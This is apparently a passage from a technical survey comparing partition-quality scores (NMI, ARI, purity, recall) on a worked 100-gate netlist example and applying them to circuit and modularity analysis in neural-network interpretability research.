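NMI is almost the same whether C disappears into B or A is split in half, because it is the harmonic mean of two shares. The first is the share of the reference's information that the program recovered, and the second is the share of the information in the program's groups that is also in the reference. When C disappears into B, the first share is 1/1.361 = 0.73 and the second is 1. When A is split, the first is 1 and the second is 1.361/1.861 = 0.73. Publishing the two shares separately would show which kind of mistake a program makes. AMI doesn't distinguish the two mistakes, since it is within 0.01 of NMI in both cases.

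ARI scores the two mistakes differently, but it gives the higher score to the program that lost a whole module. This is because splitting A separates 25 × 25 = 625 pairs that belong together, while merging B and C adds only 40 × 10 = 400 wrong pairs. Macro recall falls furthest when C disappears, because the 10 gates of C count as much as the 50 gates of A. However, it also gives a perfect score to the netlist with every gate in its own group, so it must be used with a second score.

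That untouched netlist has an NMI of only 0.34 here, but NMI's bias towards small groups can be much stronger in other cases. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (2023) compares six programs on artificial networks, including some whose built-in groups are too faint for any program to detect. One program still had a high NMI on those networks because it produced far too many groups.

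The results are different for the task scores. Absorbing C into B does not lower these scores, because the merged group happens to be exactly the subgraph for the task. Absorbing C into A lowers recall to 0.80, but the output still agrees for 99% of inputs.

One wrong wire can cause more output errors than leaving out the controller, C. Suppose C receives the wrong signal from B. The wrong and correct signals are independent, and each is 1 for one input in 100. The output is then wrong whenever exactly one of them is 1, which happens for 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of inputs. Leaving out C causes errors for 1%. If the subgraph has 100 wires, the program with the wrong wire still has an edge precision and recall of 0.99, and its groups have perfect purity, NMI and ARI.

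Losing the five backup gates does not change the output. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect the loss, because removing the other five gates breaks the returned subgraph but not the chip. NMI is slightly lower when the five backup gates are lost to another module than when all ten gates of C are lost to it.

### Scores for four purposes

How serious each mistake is depends on what the analyst wants to do with the result.

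| Purpose | Costly mistake | Scores that register it | Scores that can stay high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a hidden block | a small module inside a large group | recall for each module | accuracy, NMI, ARI |
| Understanding a design | merged modules | purity, with the number of groups | NMI alone |
| Predicting rare inputs | a missing or wrongly connected controller | agreement on the inputs that activate it | average agreement |
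| Editing a part safely | merged modules, missing backups | effects of removal on the target and on everything else | faithfulness, node precision |

Someone who suspects a malicious insertion is looking for a module like C. *Revealing cluster hierarchy in gate-level ics using block diagrams* (2019) describes a program for this purpose that groups a netlist's gates and matches the groups to the design's block diagram using the blocks' relative sizes. It assigned more than 90% of gates to the correct blocks on designs that included the OpenSPARC T1 processor. In the 100-gate example, a program could assign 90% of the gates correctly without finding any of C.

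The program is meant to narrow a later search, so the analyst may still find an insertion that sits inside a larger group. A more useful score might be the size of the group the analyst has to search, which is 50 gates if C is in B, 60 if it is in A, and 10 if only A is split. The number of groups would have to be reported as well, because otherwise one group per gate would score best.

An analyst trying to understand a design can usually repair a split more easily than a merger. With four groups, the analyst has only six pairs to try joining to restore A. Separating C from B without further clues means choosing 10 gates out of 50, and there are about 10 billion ways to do that. Real netlists do contain clues, such as shared control signals, but the difference is still a reason to weight mergers more heavily than ARI does in this example.

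A test must include rare inputs to show whether a recovered circuit predicts behaviour on them. If C is missing, a test on 100 random inputs has a 37% chance of finding no disagreement. Agreement is zero on the inputs where C acts, so scoring those inputs separately would reveal the problem. However, it is hard to know which inputs to choose before finding C.

Even with a good sample, the more faithful of two neural circuits isn't always the better predictor. Geng and colleagues compared equal-sized circuits that the same program had found for the same task in an ordinary language model. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then counted how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts (for the year task, how often it gave a valid year). When the replacement values came from other prompts, the more faithful circuit was the worse predictor in 13% to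 24% of pairs, depending on the program. In those pairs, it scored only one or two percentage points lower on average.

The losses were much larger in some other tests. When Geng and colleagues edited the known circuit for the year task at random and replaced outside signals with zeros, faithfulness favoured the worse predictor in 53% of pairs, by an average of 26 points. They blame the replacement values, which change the inputs to the remaining components. To test this, they restored some of the original outside signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so luck may explain some of the successes, although each correction also had to hold on new prompts.

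An analyst choosing between circuits to predict answers should therefore also compare the answers directly. But Geng and colleagues used 100 new prompts per task, so their test could also easily miss a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 100.

Editing needs the most demanding test. If C is in the same group as B, disabling that group to remove B's function also disables the controller. If the engineer disables only one of B's two redundant paths, nothing changes. A removal test should therefore check whether the intended function stops and whether everything else still works.

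Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran such a test on a small transformer that predicts the next step of a formal proof. Some proofs needed one logical rule and others needed a combination. Sheng and Fu removed the components that were in the circuit for a combination but not in the circuits for its individual rules. In one version of the model, accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or more. The removal was therefore selective, though in at least one task the model kept most of its accuracy on combined proofs.

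Ordinary removals may still miss harmful combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a language model's weights into small parts and identifies which ones matter for a given input. An optimizer then searches for the most damaging way to remove parts that supposedly don't matter. The division held up fairly well against about 20 steps of this search but failed against 160. That failure matters to an engineer using the division to decide what is safe to delete, even if random removals caused little damage.

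### Partition scores for neural networks

Interpretability researchers could borrow partition scores from hardware, but there are few published attempts to score a grouping of neural components against known modules. In one of the closest, *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on Boolean functions with known sub-functions, removed as many units and connections as possible without losing accuracy, and grouped the remaining units by their connections. A trial succeeded if one of the groups corresponded to the intended sub-function. They also trained 36 networks to classify two handwritten digits shown side by side, and 33 of them separated into two independent modules.

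Like the early hardware counts of complete words, a success rate of this kind gives no credit for a nearly correct group, so it doesn't show how far the other three networks were from separating. Purity or ARI would show this, but they need a correct module for every hidden unit. The known function only determines which inputs and outputs belong together, because what the hidden units do depends on training. In a harder digit task with overlapping functions, Patil and colleagues found the output modules reliably, but the middle layers often formed a single group. It isn't clear whether the program failed there or the network used the same units for several functions.

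*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) also scores the connections between groups. It matches groups of neurons one-to-one with the modules of a known target function, then calculates recall over the target's connections. A variant called assessable recall counts only connections whose two modules both have a match. If C had no match in the 100-gate example, the connection from B to C would not be counted, and assessable recall could be perfect even without the controller. A report would therefore also need to give the share of modules that have a match.

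Other researchers look for known mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights of small artificial models into components. For each known mechanism, it finds the component whose weights point in the most similar direction, then averages these similarities. Surplus components cannot lower the average, much as splitting a group cannot lower purity. Counting the components as well makes the check stricter. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) searched for three of the 100 mechanisms in one such model and recovered exactly those three. In these models, researchers know which small pieces form a mechanism, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that a general method for grouping the pieces is still needed where this is unknown.

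Work on neural networks also uses ARI and AMI, but often to compare two computed groupings. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to steer an agent through a grid. They grouped the neurons once by connections and once by correlated activity, and used ARI to measure how well the two groupings agreed. Their program then merged groups to increase both ARI and a measure of isolation, so a high final ARI is partly a result of the search. They also changed weights in the modules to check what each module did, which is more independent evidence. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) uses AMI to compare two groupings of a language model's features, one by direction and one by how often the features are active together.

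*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses ARI to measure stability. The paper divides 133 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads into communities according to the connections between them. It does this with ten random seeds, and the first result has an average ARI of 0.84 with the other nine. The 100-gate example also has an ARI of 0.84 when the controller is merged into B, so the average alone cannot show whether the small communities are stable.

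The same paper partly compares its communities with known roles. In every run, one community contained all five induction heads and two of the three name mover heads from the IOI circuit, but not the third. A researcher could use Wang and colleagues' seven classes as a reference and calculate purity and ARI over their 26 heads, as long as the score did not treat those classes as the only correct division.

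Some groupings have no reference. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that contribute to a language model's answer and judges the groups by how similarly their members behave, how often members have opposite effects, and how equal the groups are in size. The size criterion is meant to prevent one group from containing most of the neurons. In the 100-gate example, however, the correct modules have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of their sizes divided by the mean) of 0.51. Merging C into B gives two groups of 50 and lowers it to 0, the ideal value. The size criterion is therefore useful only together with the other two, which might show that C behaves differently from B.

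*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to group the features behind another model's answers and compares the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. The main comparison measures how easy the groups are to interpret. Given a description of a group, another language model had to pick out its one member from ten features. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups of the 50 most influential features, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random ones. These figures show that the automatic groups are coherent, but not whether they match the human groups. ARI could measure that match for the features that appear in both groupings.

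A borrowed score would also need exact rules for applying it. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most connected attention heads in the circuits of two models and found a Jaccard index of 0.67. Many heads were tied, and the program had ranked tied heads by their order in the list. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03, although the circuits had not changed.

A more basic objection is that neurons may be the wrong elements to group. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports that many of the vision models, language models and recurrent networks studied had no separate groups of neurons for different functions. They did have separate subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the space of all neuron activations. Saha and colleagues checked the subspaces by selective ablation. A partition of the neurons could therefore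 score badly on a network that is quite modular. Researchers could partition the directions instead, but the program and the reference would need to use the same directions.

### Removal tests for netlists

Hardware analysts could borrow removal tests in return. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on a simulated chip to make a point about neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether three games started, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games.

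Jonas and Kording argue against calling any of those 385 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to simple functions, such as adders, that one game needs and another does not. They suggest that the results would mean more if the processor could repeat a single operation at every step. An analyst could follow this advice on a recovered netlist by running one instruction at a time and removing whole groups of gates instead of single transistors.

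Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, replace the outputs of a whole group of neurons with their averages and measure the change in each of the network's outputs separately. A hardware analyst could do the same with a group of gates, but would have to substitute constants or values recorded on other inputs, because an average of 0s and 1s is not a valid signal in a digital chip. The resulting list would show which outputs depend on the group, information that neither NMI nor a type label records.

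Removing parts one at a time would miss the backup in B. Testing every pair would take 4,950 runs for the gates in the 100-gate netlist and about 6.2 million for the transistors in the Atari processor. Removing recovered groups takes fewer runs. If one group contains both redundant paths, removing it disables both; otherwise, the analyst has to remove the groups that contain them at the same time.

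Random inputs could also miss the effect of removing C, and an attacker could build a malicious block that responds far less often. A hardware analyst has an advantage over an interpretability researcher here, because the analyst can use a SAT solver to compare the netlist with and without C. If C responds only to a particular sequence of inputs, the analyst would have to extend the comparison over many clock cycles, which is harder for the solver.
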